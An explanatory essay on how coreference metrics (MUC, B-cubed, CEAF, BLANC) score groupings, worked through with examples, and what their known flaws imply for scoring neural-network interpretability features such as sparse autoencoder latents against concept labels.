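# What the coreference metric disputes teach about scoring interpretability features

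## Scoring groups of mentions and scoring model features

Coreference resolution is the task of finding the phrases in a text that refer to the same thing and grouping them. Question answering, dialogue systems and machine translation all depend on it. Spanish, for instance, often drops the subject pronoun, and a translation program once rendered a female professor in a news story as "he" because it had not correctly identified the speaker. Researchers have argued since 1995 about how to score the groups that a coreference system produces. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, face a similar problem. When they find a part of a network that is active on certain inputs, such as pictures of dogs, they want to measure how well those inputs match a concept that people recognise. The more alike the two scoring problems are, the more the difficulties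 found in coreference will apply to interpretability.

### Mentions, entities and links

The translation mishap comes from *Coreference Resolution and Entity Linking* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), which explains the task with an invented news item. In the item, Victoria Chen, a bank's finance chief who came from a rival, gets a large raise when she becomes the bank's president. The item contains nine mentions, which are phrases that refer to something. Four refer to Chen ("Victoria Chen", "her", "the 38-year-old" and "she") and three to the bank ("Megabucks Banking", "the company" and "Megabucks"). Each of these groups is an entity. The other two mentions, "her pay" and the rival "Lotsabucks", are singletons, meaning entities with only one mention.

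Part of the task is deciding which phrases to group. A first pass over the item might find 13 candidate phrases, including the "It" in "It is widely known", which refers to nothing. Annotation schemes also differ in what they label. OntoNotes, a popular collection of annotated text, does not label singletons (entities mentioned only once), although Jurafsky and Martin put them at 60% to 70% of all entities.

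A link is a pair of mentions in the same entity. An entity with n mentions contains n(n − 1)/2 links, so Chen's has six, the bank's has three and the singletons have none. That makes nine links among the 36 possible pairs of the nine mentions.

To score a system, researchers compare its entities (the response) with entities that human annotators have marked (the key). Suppose a system correctly groups "Victoria Chen", "her" and "she" as one entity and the two names of the bank as another, but wrongly pairs "the 38-year-old" with "the company". It leaves the two singletons unlinked. The response then has five links, and four of them are right. Precision is the share of the response that is right, here 4/5. Recall is the share of the key that the system found, here 4/9. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR/(P + R), which is closer to the lower figure than an ordinary average would be. Here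 it is 0.57. The two correct singletons don't raise the score, because a singleton has no links. The main coreference metrics differ in whether they count links, mentions or whole entities.

Most systems have to find the mentions themselves, so the key and the response may not contain the same ones. *Scoring Coreference Partitions of Predicted Mentions* (Pradhan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) gives a small example in which the key has the entities {a, b, c} and {d, e, f, g}, and the response has {a, b}, {c, d} and {f, g, h, i}. The response is missing mention e and includes two spurious mentions, h and i. Five of its eight links involve h or i, and only two (ab and fg) are also in the key.

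### The same problem in databases

Entity resolution is this grouping problem with database records in place of phrases. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2020) reviews some of its important uses. The US census has to avoid counting a student once at college and again at the parents' home. After the civil war in El Salvador, a United Nations commission collected testimony about killings, which sometimes included several reports on the same victim with conflicting details. By one count, 15,980 publications in MEDLINE, a database of biomedical articles, have an author listed as "J. Lee".

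Binette, Baek and colleagues (2024) explicitly connect entity resolution to coreference in *How to Evaluate Entity Resolution Systems*. They treat every record as a mention of an entity and call two records coreferent if they refer to the same entity. If record A matches B, and B matches C, then A matches C, so the records fall into non-overlapping groups, called a partition. Their example is the inventors named on US patents, who number in the millions, many with only a handful of patents each. Entity resolution has also borrowed metrics from coreference. *OC-AND* (2026), a benchmark for telling apart authors who share a name, uses B-cubed, a coreference metric from 1998.

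Databases also show why researchers in both fields prefer precision and recall to a count of correct decisions. Binette and colleagues calculate that in a database of 1,000,010 records, a person with ten records accounts for 45 matching pairs and ten million non-matching ones. A program that linked no records would therefore be right about nearly every pair.

Jurafsky and Martin use "entity resolution" differently, to mean the further step of linking an entity in a text to a particular person or place in the world, often through a Wikipedia page.

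### Neurons, sparse autoencoders and circuits

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a word in context, into a long list of numbers at each layer. A neuron is one position in such a list, and its activation is the number an input produces there. Single neurons are often hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) take this as a sign that networks store many pieces of information on top of one another.

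A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to pull these pieces apart. It takes the activations x from one layer, computes a longer list z in which most entries are zero, and rebuilds x from z:

z = σ(E(x − b)), x̂ = Dz + b

E and D are learned matrices, and b is a learned vector. The function σ keeps z sparse, in some designs by setting negative values to zero and in others by keeping only the K largest values. Training reduces the difference between x and its reconstruction x̂, usually with a penalty on activity in z. This expresses a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. A latent is one of these items together with its activation on every input.

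That training objective contains no concepts. *Position* (2025) defines a concept as a characteristic that an input may or may not have, and calls a feature interpretable if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. Researchers have to check whether a given latent meets that description, and they need a reference to check it against. The reference can be a set of concept labels, such as a yes or no for "striped belly" for every picture of a bird. It can also be a text explanation, a phrase such as "pets" that a person or a language model has written to describe a neuron.

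The two kinds of reference are equivalent in practice. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that a text explanation becomes a set of labels once crowd workers, an existing dataset or another model determines which inputs it fits. The scorer then has two lists of equal length, one with the unit's activation on each input and one with the concept's presence. The paper fits the evaluation methods of 19 studies into this form.

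A circuit is a larger object, a subset of a model's components and connections that, according to whoever proposes it, carries out some task.

### Precision and recall for a latent, and their swapped names

Let A be the set of inputs on which a latent is active and C the set of inputs that carry the concept. Precision is |A ∩ C| / |A|, the share of the latent's active inputs that carry the concept. Recall is |A ∩ C| / |C|, the share of the concept's inputs on which the latent is active. F1 is 2|A ∩ C| / (|A| + |C|).

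Klotz and colleagues score latents this way, and so does *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses artificial data with known features. Both count a latent as active whenever its value is above zero. Oikarinen and colleagues count only a top slice of a neuron's activations, for example the highest 5%. A stricter cut-off shrinks A, which can only lower recall, and it raises precision if the strongest activations match the label more often than the weaker ones. Two papers can therefore report different scores for the same unit and labels.

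Oikarinen and colleagues give a toy example with six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A "pets" neuron is active on the dogs and the cat. The table compares this neuron with four candidate concepts.

| Concept | Images with the concept | Of these, neuron active on | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 |
| cat | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 |
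| pet | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The original paper gives this example with the precision and recall columns swapped. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the neuron's activity as the truth and the explanation as the prediction, which they call simulation. Their "recall" is therefore the share of active inputs that carry the concept, which the table here lists as precision. They say the choice is arbitrary, and an appendix describes the opposite framing, classification, in which the neuron predicts the concept. Changing the framing swaps false positives and false negatives but leaves true positives unchanged.

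Earlier studies used both framings, so a statement that an explanation "has high recall" means little unless the reader knows which side counted as the prediction. Of the two, classification matches coreference scoring, which tests the system's output. F1 is the same in both framings because swapping A and C doesn't change its formula.

### Where the two problems match

In the analogy with coreference, each input corresponds to a mention. The inputs that contain a concept correspond to a key entity, and the inputs that activate a latent correspond to a response entity. Two inputs that both activate the latent form a link in the response, and a concept that occurs in only one test input is a singleton.

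This parallel is an inference from the structure of the two tasks, but Luo (2005) suggested something close to it. In *On Coreference Resolution Performance Metrics*, Luo proposed a metric called CEAF and remarked that the same scheme would work for comparing any system's objects with reference objects, provided that one can define the similarity of two objects. One of Luo's similarity measures for a pair of entities is twice the number of shared mentions, divided by the sum of the two entities' sizes. This is the F1 formula for a latent and a concept, with mentions in place of inputs. The two fields therefore already use the same arithmetic to compare one group with another, and they begin to differ when they compare whole collections of groups.

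### Where the match fails

In a coreference key, each mention belongs to exactly one entity, but latents can overlap. A picture of a striped bird fits the concepts "bird", "striped" and "animal", and a dozen latents may be active on it. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) sorts concepts into parents and children by whether the region that a concept's neurons jointly pick out contains another whole concept. Entities in a coreference key can't contain one another, although phrases can. "Her" is part of "her pay", but the two belong to separate entities. Latents and concepts also don't have to match one to one. Klotz and colleagues allow several latents to match one concept, because SAEs often split a concept up, and one latent to match several concepts.

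In a partition, a misplaced mention makes two entities wrong. If "the 38-year-old" is put in the bank's entity, that entity gains a wrong mention and Chen's entity loses a correct one. Latents can overlap, so a latent that is active on far too many inputs takes nothing away from any other latent. A scorer who wants to penalize this excess has to do so deliberately.

Activations also vary in strength, whereas a mention either belongs to an entity or doesn't. Klotz and colleagues deliberately ignore strength, because they regard a latent that stands for one thing at low strength and another at high strength as badly disentangled and want it to score lower. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) uses a purity score that gives an input more weight the more strongly it activates the latent. A latent that is strongly active on dogs and faintly active on a scatter of other pictures would score poorly by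 the first method and well by the second.

Some evidence suggests that degrees of activation carry information. Oikarinen and colleagues tested metrics on neurons whose function they knew, such as those in a classifier's final layer, and measured how well each metric ranked correct explanations above incorrect ones. Correlation, which uses the full activations, averaged 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and F1 averaged 0.81. Correlation did better, but hardly by enough to rule out F1.

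A deeper difference is that nobody has an answer key listing the features a trained model really uses. In coreference, annotators create the key by reading the text, and a reader's understanding is the standard the system has to meet. Human concept labels describe the inputs, and Klotz and colleagues use them as a stand-in for human judgement about the latents. A low score can then mean that a latent mixes unrelated things, or that it tracks something definite for which the annotators had no label.

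Entity resolution often lacks an answer key too. *Case Count Metric for Comparative Analysis of Entity Resolution Results* (Talburt, Mohammed and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that compares two groupings of the same records when the true grouping is unknown. The program counts how many groups from the first stay the same in the second, merge into larger groups, split into smaller ones or overlap with several. These counts show how the two results differ, but not which is better. Still, each patent has actual inventors, and a clerk with enough documents could identify them. The equivalent check for a model's features is much less clear.

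Circuits fit the parallel with coreference worst. A circuit is a graph, so one can compare its connections with those of a reference circuit and compute precision and recall. But proposing a circuit also means claiming that its parts cause the behaviour, and testing that claim requires changing something and observing the result.

Klotz and colleagues note that even a single latent may match an attribute only because the attribute tends to occur together with something else. They therefore add a test with pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as a solid or striped belly, and check whether the matched latents switch on or off as they should. The standard coreference metrics compare finished groupings and don't involve such an experiment.

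### Two demands on a metric

Luo wants any metric to have two properties, discriminativity and interpretability. Discriminativity is the ability to tell a good system from a bad one. Luo admits that this sounds trivial, but adds that some metrics in use had failed at it. Interpretability means that the score gives an intuitive sense of how much is right, so a reader who sees a high percentage can expect most mentions to be in the right entities. This sense of the word is unrelated to interpretability as the study of neural networks.

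A metric can meet one demand better than the other. The ACE-value, the official score of the Automatic Content Extraction evaluations, set a penalty for each type of error and compared the total with the penalty for a system that outputs nothing. Luo grants that it avoids the faults of the older link-counting metric, MUC. But the ACE-value does not give the percentage of entities that are correct, and it is negative for a system with enough errors. *Which Coreference Evaluation Metric Do You Trust?* (Moosavi and Strube, 2016) adopts both demands and specifies that a system that resolves nothing should score zero.

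Both demands make sense for latents. In the table for the "pets" neuron, precision is 1 for both "pet" and "animal", so precision alone cannot separate the right concept from one that is too broad. F1 does separate them, but its values are hard to interpret. The neuron gets an F1 of 0.67 for "animal" because it is active only on animals but misses half of them. A neuron that was active on all six images, and so carried no information about them, would get the same 0.67 for "pet".

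## How MUC, B-cubed, CEAF and BLANC compute a score

F1 compares one group with one other group. But a text usually has many entities, and a system's entities seldom match the annotators' one to one, so a scorer also needs a rule for comparing the two whole collections. Coreference researchers mostly use four such rules, each proposed in response to a complaint about the earlier ones.

The example from Pradhan and colleagues is small enough to score by hand under all four metrics. The key has seven mentions, grouped into the entities K₁ = {a, b, c} and K₂ = {d, e, f, g}. The response has eight, grouped into R₁ = {a, b}, R₂ = {c, d} and R₃ = {f, g, h, i}. It misses e and adds the spurious mentions h and i. Pradhan and colleagues published their calculations because the papers that introduced B-cubed and CEAF showed only cases in which the key and response had the same mentions, and other researchers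 had devised conflicting rules for cases in which they differed.

### MUC: the fewest missing links

MUC, the oldest of the four metrics, is named after the Message Understanding Conferences, a series of evaluations for programs that extract information from text. Vilain, Burger and colleagues described it in *A Model-Theoretic Coreference Scoring Scheme* for the sixth conference, in 1995.

Annotators at the time recorded an entity as a list of links. To show that A, B, C and D corefer, they could write A–B, B–C and B–D. The scorer in use before MUC relied on the listed links, and it gave wrong results when a system joined the same mentions differently. Suppose the system wrote A–B and C–D. Both links are correct, since all four mentions corefer, but C–D is not on the annotators' list. Three links can join four mentions in 16 different ways, and the annotators listed only one of them.

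Vilain and colleagues compare the groups that the links produce, so it no longer matters which links anyone wrote down. Joining n mentions takes at least n − 1 links. If the response scatters a key entity over p pieces, it takes p − 1 more links to put the entity back together. Recall is the share of the necessary links that the response already has:

recall = Σ(|Kᵢ| − |p(Kᵢ)|) / Σ(|Kᵢ| − 1)

Here |Kᵢ| is the number of mentions in a key entity, p(Kᵢ) is the set of pieces the response divides that entity into, and the sums run over all key entities. A mention missing from the response counts as its own piece. Precision uses the same formula with key and response swapped, so the key divides the response's entities. The response divides A, B, C and D into two pieces, so recall is (4 − 2)/(4 − 1) = 2/3 and precision is 1.

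MUC thus counts fewer links than there are pairs of mentions. K₂ contains six pairs, but three links are enough to connect it.

In the running example, the response divides K₁ into {a, b} and {c}, and K₂ into {d}, {e} and {f, g}. Recall is

((3 − 2) + (4 − 3)) / ((3 − 1) + (4 − 1)) = 2/5 = 0.40.

In the other direction, the key leaves R₁ whole, divides R₂ into {c} and {d}, and divides R₃ into {f, g}, {h} and {i}. Precision is

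((2 − 1) + (2 − 2) + (4 − 3)) / ((2 − 1) + (2 − 1) + (4 − 1)) = 2/5 = 0.40,

and F1 is 0.40 as well. The two links that earn credit are a–b and f–g.

The method also takes little computation. Once a program has grouped the mentions, it only has to count pieces, whereas the older procedure had to list every link that the annotators' links implied.

### B-cubed: a score for every mention

Amit Bagga and Breck Baldwin proposed B-cubed in 1998. In the same year Baldwin, Morton and colleagues, in *Description of the UPenn CAMP System as Used for Coreference*, explained what they thought was wrong with MUC. (They call a mention an "entity" and an entity an "equivalence class", as other papers of the period do.)

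Baldwin and colleagues complain that MUC gives a system no credit for keeping a singleton separate from everything else, though they concede that whether to annotate singletons at all is "a bit of a philosophical issue". They also complain that MUC treats all wrong links alike. In their example, a text has twelve mentions in three entities, two with five mentions each and one with two. One system wrongly merges the small entity with a large one, and another merges the two large ones. MUC gives both a precision of 9/10, because each merger takes one wrong link. Baldwin and colleagues consider the second error worse because it wrongly makes more mentions coreferent. It creates 25 wrong pairs, while the first creates 10.

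B-cubed scores each mention separately. Let K(m) be the key entity that contains mention m, and R(m) the response entity that contains it. Then

precision(m) = |K(m) ∩ R(m)| / |R(m)|

recall(m) = |K(m) ∩ R(m)| / |K(m)|

Overall precision is the average over the mentions in the response, and overall recall is the average over the mentions in the key. The overlap includes m itself, so a correct singleton gets full marks. On the twelve mentions, the system that merges the small entity with a large one has a precision of 16/21, or 0.76, and the system that merges the two large ones has a precision of 7/12, or 0.58. Both systems have a recall of 1.

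The next table applies the formulas to the running example.

| Mention | Key entity | Response entity | Mentions shared | Recall credit | Precision credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | K₁ | R₁ | 2 | 2/3 each | 1 each |
| c | K₁ | R₂ | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| d | K₂ | R₂ | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| e | K₂ | none | 0 | 0 | – |
| f, g | K₂ | R₃ | 2 | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| h, i | none | R₃ | 0 | – | 0 each |

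The recall credits add up to 35/12, and dividing by the key's seven mentions gives a recall of 5/12, or 0.42. The precision credits add up to 4, and dividing by the response's eight mentions gives a precision of 0.50. F1 is 5/11, or 0.45. Pradhan and colleagues report 0.46 because they round recall before combining it with precision.

They also write the formula in a form that handles each overlap in one step:

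recall = Σᵢ Σⱼ (|Kᵢ ∩ Rⱼ|² / |Kᵢ|) / Σᵢ |Kᵢ|

The square is there because every one of the |Kᵢ ∩ Rⱼ| mentions in an overlap receives the same credit, |Kᵢ ∩ Rⱼ|/|Kᵢ|.

The average can weight mentions equally or unequally. Baldwin and colleagues recommend equal weights for information extraction, where every mention may carry a fact. For web search, where a user sees documents grouped by the person or thing they concern, they give each entity equal weight and divide it among the entity's mentions. With those weights, the two faulty systems get precisions of 0.80 and 0.75, which narrows the gap between them to 0.05. Pradhan and colleagues compute the version that weights mentions equally.

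The system that Baldwin and colleagues entered in the seventh conference had 81% precision under MUC and 78% under B-cubed, but its recall dropped from 45% to 31%. They attributed the drop to the system's failure to join large groups. MUC counts a failure to join two parts of a group as one missing link, whether the parts are single mentions or long chains. Under B-cubed, every mention in each part loses recall, and loses more the larger the other part is.

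Bagga and Baldwin also described an algorithm for scoring coreference across documents, where a program has to work out which articles mentioning the same name are about the same person.

### CEAF: one partner for each entity

Because B-cubed looks up the entity around each mention separately, several key entities can get credit from the same response entity. In Luo's example, a system puts the same twelve mentions in one entity. That entity contains every mention of each key entity, so B-cubed recall is 1, even though none of the three key entities appears in the response as an entity. Luo's metric, the Constrained Entity-Alignment F-Measure (CEAF), matches each key entity with at most one response entity, and each response entity with at most one key entity.

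To match entities, a scorer first needs a measure of how similar two of them are. Luo rejects two simple measures. If only identical entities count as similar, then {a, b} and {a} both get 0 against the key entity {a, b, c}, although {a, b} is clearly closer. If any overlap is enough, both get 1. The two measures that Luo adopts are graded:

φ₃(K, R) = |K ∩ R|

φ₄(K, R) = 2|K ∩ R| / (|K| + |R|)

CEAF can measure the similarity of two groups by the number of mentions they share or by the F1 of one group against the other. Compared with {a, b, c}, the group {a, b} shares 2 mentions and has an F1 of 0.8, while {a} shares 1 mention and has an F1 of 0.5.

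The scorer then looks for the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity, Φ, and compares this total with what a perfect match would give:

recall = Φ / Σφ(Kᵢ, Kᵢ)

precision = Φ / Σφ(Rⱼ, Rⱼ)

Mention-based CEAF uses φ₃, under which an entity's similarity to itself is its number of mentions, so the denominators are the numbers of mentions in the key and in the response. Entity-based CEAF uses φ₄, under which an entity's similarity to itself is 1, so the denominators are the numbers of entities in each. Luo interprets the mention-based score as the percentage of mentions in the right entities and the entity-based score as the percentage of entities the system recognised correctly.

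These are the similarities in the running example, with φ₃ first and φ₄ in brackets.

| | R₁ = {a, b} | R₂ = {c, d} | R₃ = {f, g, h, i} |
|---|---|---|---|
| K₁ = {a, b, c} | 2 (0.80) | 1 (0.40) | 0 (0) |
| K₂ = {d, e, f, g} | 0 (0) | 1 (0.33) | 2 (0.50) |

Under both measures, total similarity Φ is highest when K₁ is matched with R₁ and K₂ with R₃, which leaves R₂ unmatched. For mention-based CEAF, Φ is 2 + 2 = 4. Recall is 4/7, or 0.57, precision is 4/8, or 0.50, and F1 is 0.53. For entity-based CEAF, Φ is 0.80 + 0.50 = 1.30. Recall is 1.30/2 = 0.65, precision is 1.30/3 = 0.43, and F1 is 0.52. Mentions c and d get no credit in R₂ because it is unmatched, whereas B-cubed gave each partial credit.

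The matching is easy to see here because the two key entities have different best partners. When two key entities have the same best partner, the scorer has to decide which one gets it. In *A Performance Metric for Coreference Resolution*, an IBM research report from February 2005, Luo used a greedy procedure that pairs the two most similar entities, sets them aside, and repeats with those that remain. Luo describes the result as an approximation, and it can miss the best matching. For example, suppose the key is X = {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} and Y = {6, 7}, and the response is P = {1, 2, 3, 6, 7} and Q = {4, 5}. The greedy procedure first pairs X with P, which share three mentions. That leaves Y with Q, which share none, so the total is three. Pairing X with Q and Y with P gives a total of four.

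Ten key entities and ten response entities can be matched in 10! = 3,628,800 ways, so trying every matching quickly becomes impractical as entities are added. The version of CEAF that Luo presented later in 2005 uses the Kuhn–Munkres algorithm, a method from the 1950s whose running time grows only polynomially with the number of entities. The algorithm assigns a number to every entity so that the numbers for any key entity and any response entity add up to at least the similarity of that pair. The total similarity of a matching therefore can't exceed the sum of all the numbers.

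For X and Y, the algorithm starts each key entity at its highest similarity, which is 3 for X and 2 for Y, and starts P and Q at 0. It can match a pair only if the pair's two numbers add up to exactly its similarity. At first only X–P and Y–P qualify, so X and Y can't both be matched. The algorithm then lowers X to 2 and Y to 1 and raises P to 1. Both pairs still qualify, and now X–Q does too, so the algorithm can match X with Q and Y with P. The four numbers add up to 2 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 4, which equals the total similarity of the new matching and proves that no other matching has a higher total.

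Luo allows similarity measures other than φ₃ and φ₄. Another measure could give partial credit to two mentions that overlap but have different boundaries, or give names more weight than pronouns. But Luo regards it as essential that the total comes from the best one-to-one matching.

### BLANC: pairs that belong together and pairs that don't

Recasens and Hovy (2010) proposed the fourth metric, BLANC (BiLateral Assessment of Noun-Phrase Coreference), because they were dissatisfied with how the other three treat singletons. They object that MUC ignores singletons and that B-cubed and CEAF let them inflate the score. BLANC adapts a measure that W. M. Rand proposed in 1971 for comparing any two groupings of the same items. Rand's index is based on the idea that the items a group leaves out define it just as much as the items it contains.

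The Rand index is the share of all pairs on which the two groupings agree, either because both put the pair together or because both keep it apart. Let Cₖ be the set of pairs that the key puts in the same entity and Nₖ the set of pairs that it puts in different entities, with Cᵣ and Nᵣ for the response. For n mentions,

Rand index = (|Cₖ ∩ Cᵣ| + |Nₖ ∩ Nᵣ|) / (n(n − 1)/2)

In practice the pairs in Nₖ far outnumber those in Cₖ. *Coreference* (Recasens Potau 2010), the doctoral thesis that includes the BLANC article, gives the example of a short news text about a summit in Sharm el-Sheikh. The text has 14 mentions and hence 91 pairs, of which four corefer and 87 don't. A hypothetical system finds two of the four coreferring pairs and adds three wrong ones. It agrees with the key on those two and on 84 of the pairs that don't corefer, so its Rand index is 86/91, or 0.945. A system that linked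 nothing would agree with the key on all 87 and get a higher score, 0.956, despite finding none of the coreferring pairs.

Longer texts usually make the imbalance worse, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of mentions while most entities stay small. In AnCora-Es, a Spanish collection, 86% of the entities are singletons. Recasens Potau also scored eight invented responses to a text with 70 mentions, in which only 10 of the 2,415 pairs corefer. Seven had a Rand index of at least 99.5%, including one with no links. The eighth put all 70 mentions in one entity. The BLANC scores for the first seven ranged from 49.9% to 97.6%.

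A version of the Rand index corrected for chance agreement already existed. Recasens Potau considers it unhelpful for coreference because the correction depends only on the number of pairs in the same group and so ignores singletons.

The same arithmetic applies to scoring a latent against a concept. If a concept occurs in 1% of the inputs, a latent that is never active agrees with 99% of the labels.

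BLANC retains both kinds of pair but calculates an F1 for each kind and then averages the two:

Fc = 2|Cₖ ∩ Cᵣ| / (|Cₖ| + |Cᵣ|)

Fn = 2|Nₖ ∩ Nᵣ| / (|Nₖ| + |Nᵣ|)

BLANC = (Fc + Fn)/2

Fc is the F1 over links, which was 0.57 for the news item about Victoria Chen. The pairs in Nₖ contribute at most half of the BLANC score, however many there are. For the summit text, Fc is 0.44 and Fn is 0.97, so BLANC is 0.71. A system that linked nothing would score only 0.49, with an Fc of 0 and an Fn of 0.98.

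Recasens and Hovy use equal weights by default. The average text in the collections they examined had between 60% and 80% singletons, and a plain average seemed best to them for such texts. For unusual texts, such as one with a single coreferent pair, they offer a weighted form, αFc + (1 − α)Fn, in which the user chooses α.

The original definition assumed that the key and the response contain the same mentions. *An Extension of BLANC to System Mentions* (Luo, Pradhan and colleagues, 2014) dropped that assumption. In the running example, the response lacks e, so it does not contain the pair de. The extended version still counts that pair in |Cₖ|, which lowers recall. It also counts pairs that involve the spurious h or i in |Cᵣ| or |Nᵣ|, which lowers precision. If the two sides have the same mentions, the extended score equals the original BLANC. The extended score is Fn if neither side has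 any coreference links, and Fc if both sides put everything in one entity. If neither side has any pairs at all, the score is 1 when the mentions are the same and 0 otherwise.

The key in the running example has nine coreferent pairs and the response has eight. They share two, ab and fg, so Fc is 4/17, or 0.24. The key has 12 pairs that don't corefer, one for each combination of a mention from K₁ with a mention from K₂, and the response has 20. They share eight: ad, af, ag, bd, bf, bg, cf and cg. Of the key's other four, the response lacks ae, be and ce because it omits e, and it wrongly links c with d. Fn is therefore 16/32, or 0.50. The average of Fc and Fn is 25/68, or 0.37, which Pradhan and colleagues report as 0.36, again because of rounding.

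Recasens and Hovy had preferred to score the detection of mentions separately, with its own precision and recall, and to apply BLANC only to the mentions that both sides contain. In the running example, mention detection would have a precision of 6/8 and a recall of 6/7, and the grouping of a, b, c, d, f and g would have a BLANC score of 0.60. One missing mention and two spurious ones account for the whole drop from 0.60 to 0.37.

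### The metrics side by side

The running example contains no singletons, but the news item about Victoria Chen has two, "her pay" and "Lotsabucks", and the system correctly linked neither to another mention. Excluding them from scoring leaves MUC at 0.67 but lowers B-cubed from 0.77 to 0.70, mention-based CEAF from 0.78 to 0.71 and BLANC from 0.73 to 0.68. Entity-based CEAF falls the most, from 0.81 to 0.66, because it gives the single mention "Lotsabucks" the same weight as Chen's entity, which has four mentions.

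The formulas also differ in how well they would handle groups that overlap, as latents do. The papers that introduced them deal only with partitions, so this comparison is inferred from the definitions. B-cubed uses the one response entity that contains a mention, but an input may activate a dozen latents. MUC's count of missing links is correct only if each mention falls into a single piece. BLANC could still record whether two inputs share a latent, but not how many they share. CEAF requires only a measure of similarity between two groups, so its formula works unchanged for overlapping latents.

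The CoNLL shared tasks, two coreference competitions in 2011 and 2012, ranked systems by the average of MUC, B-cubed and entity-based CEAF. Moosavi and Strube later proposed LEA, which counts links but also takes account of entities.

| Metric | Unit counted | Matching rule | A correct singleton | F1 in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUC | Fewest links that connect an entity | No matching of entities; each side divides the other's entities into pieces | Has no effect | 0.40 |
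| B-cubed | Mention | For each mention, the key and response entities that contain it; entities can serve repeatedly | Counts as one mention with full marks | 0.45 (published as 0.46) |
| CEAF, mention-based | Mention | Best one-to-one matching of entities | Counts as one mention | 0.53 |
| CEAF, entity-based | Entity | Best one-to-one matching of entities | Counts as one whole entity | 0.52 |
| BLANC | Pair of mentions, together or apart | Same pair on the other side | Adds no links, but adds a pair kept apart for every other mention | 0.37 (published as 0.36) |

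## Scores that favour answers that are too broad or too narrow

A program can put every mention in a text into one entity, or leave each mention on its own, without analysing the text. Both outputs, known as boundary cases, should score badly, so they provide a quick check on a metric. Luo ran this check in 2005 on MUC, B-cubed and CEAF, which are still the popular coreference metrics according to *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026).

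### Four responses to one key

Luo scores four responses to the twelve-mention text from Baldwin and colleagues. The key for that text has two entities with five mentions each and one entity with two. The table gives F1 scores, and Luo considers each response in it worse than the one above. BLANC did not yet exist when Luo wrote, so its column comes from applying the BLANC formula to the same responses.

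| Response | MUC | B-cubed | CEAF, mention-based | CEAF, entity-based | BLANC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small entity merged with a large one | 0.947 | 0.865 | 0.833 | 0.733 | 0.841 |
| Two large entities merged | 0.947 | 0.737 | 0.583 | 0.667 | 0.621 |
| All twelve mentions in one entity | 0.900 | 0.545 | 0.417 | 0.294 | 0.241 |
| Twelve singletons | none | 0.400 | 0.250 | 0.178 | 0.405 |

Baldwin and colleagues had already complained about the fault shown by the tie at 0.947. The 0.900 for putting all twelve mentions in one entity is more striking. The key has nine links and that entity has eleven, so recall is 9/9 and precision is 9/11. A program could produce this response without processing the text, yet it scores only 0.047 less than a response with a single wrong merger. The response with twelve singletons has no links, so its MUC precision is 0/0 and it gets no score.

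BLANC is the only metric here that ranks the response that links nothing above the response that links everything. Of the 66 pairs of mentions, 45 don't corefer, so linking nothing gets more pairs right. Luo's opposite ranking is reasonable for this text, which has no singletons in its key, but it would be harder to defend for a text in which most mentions are singletons.

Luo then varied a real system. On the test documents of the sixth Message Understanding Conference, the system received the key's mentions and had only to group them. A penalty setting controlled how many entities it produced. These are four of the eleven settings:

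| Entities produced | MUC F1 | Mention-based CEAF F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 561 | 0.851 | 0.750 |
| 483 | 0.857 | 0.768 |
| 403 | 0.865 | 0.741 |
| 113 | 0.902 | 0.445 |

CEAF peaks at 483 entities, close to the number in the key. MUC rises almost continuously as the number of entities falls, and is highest for the output with 113. Most of that contrast comes from this one extreme setting. Between 561 and 403 entities, MUC gains 0.014 and CEAF loses 0.009, and Luo tested nothing between 403 and 113. The sweep clearly shows that MUC favours outputs with fewer entities, but the effect is slight among outputs that a researcher might seriously submit.

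### One entity for a whole test set

Moosavi and Strube linked all the key's mentions into a single entity on a much larger collection, the English test set of the CoNLL 2012 competition. This gave a MUC recall of 100%, precision of 78.44% and F1 of 87.91%. The three state-of-the-art resolvers in their comparison all had a MUC F1 of about 72.6%.

The counts explain how precision stays so high. The key has 19,764 mentions in 4,532 entities, which need 15,232 links. A precision of 78.44% means that the merged output has only about 4,200 further links, one wrong link for each merger. (That number fits one merged entity for each of the test set's 348 sections better than one for the entire collection.)

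Moosavi and Strube also merged all the mentions that a system had detected, and the result was very different. MUC F1 was 44.28%, with a recall of 88.01% and a precision of 29.58%. OntoNotes, the source of the test set, does not label singletons, so a phrase that corefers with nothing is absent from the key. Each such phrase adds a wrong link to the merged entity. When they left all the detected mentions as singletons, B-cubed precision was 39.05%. A singleton earns full precision if its mention is in the key and none otherwise, so about 61% of the detected mentions were not in the key.

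A score of 44.28% is far below what real resolvers get, so the merged output could not have won the competition. B-cubed penalizes that output far more heavily than MUC does, with an F1 of 4.91% on detected mentions. MUC's fault is worst when the system receives the key's mentions, as it did in Luo's sweep.

### Two readings of a perfect recall

Luo thinks B-cubed also has a problem with extreme responses. The response that puts all twelve mentions in a single entity gets a recall of 100% and a precision of 37.5%, while the response that makes each mention its own entity gets a precision of 100% and a recall of 25%. Luo calls both 100% scores counterintuitive, because neither response contains any of the three key entities.

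Moosavi and Strube answer that the recall depends on the evaluator's point of view, because all the mentions that belong together are together. The singletons can be defended in a similar way, since a response that links nothing contains no wrong link between two mentions. This reading fits the ordinary meaning of "recall" and "precision" better. Recall measures what is missing, and nothing is missing from an entity that contains every mention. Precision measures the excess, and it is low here, at 37.5%. Luo's objection matters mainly if someone reports only one of the two figures.

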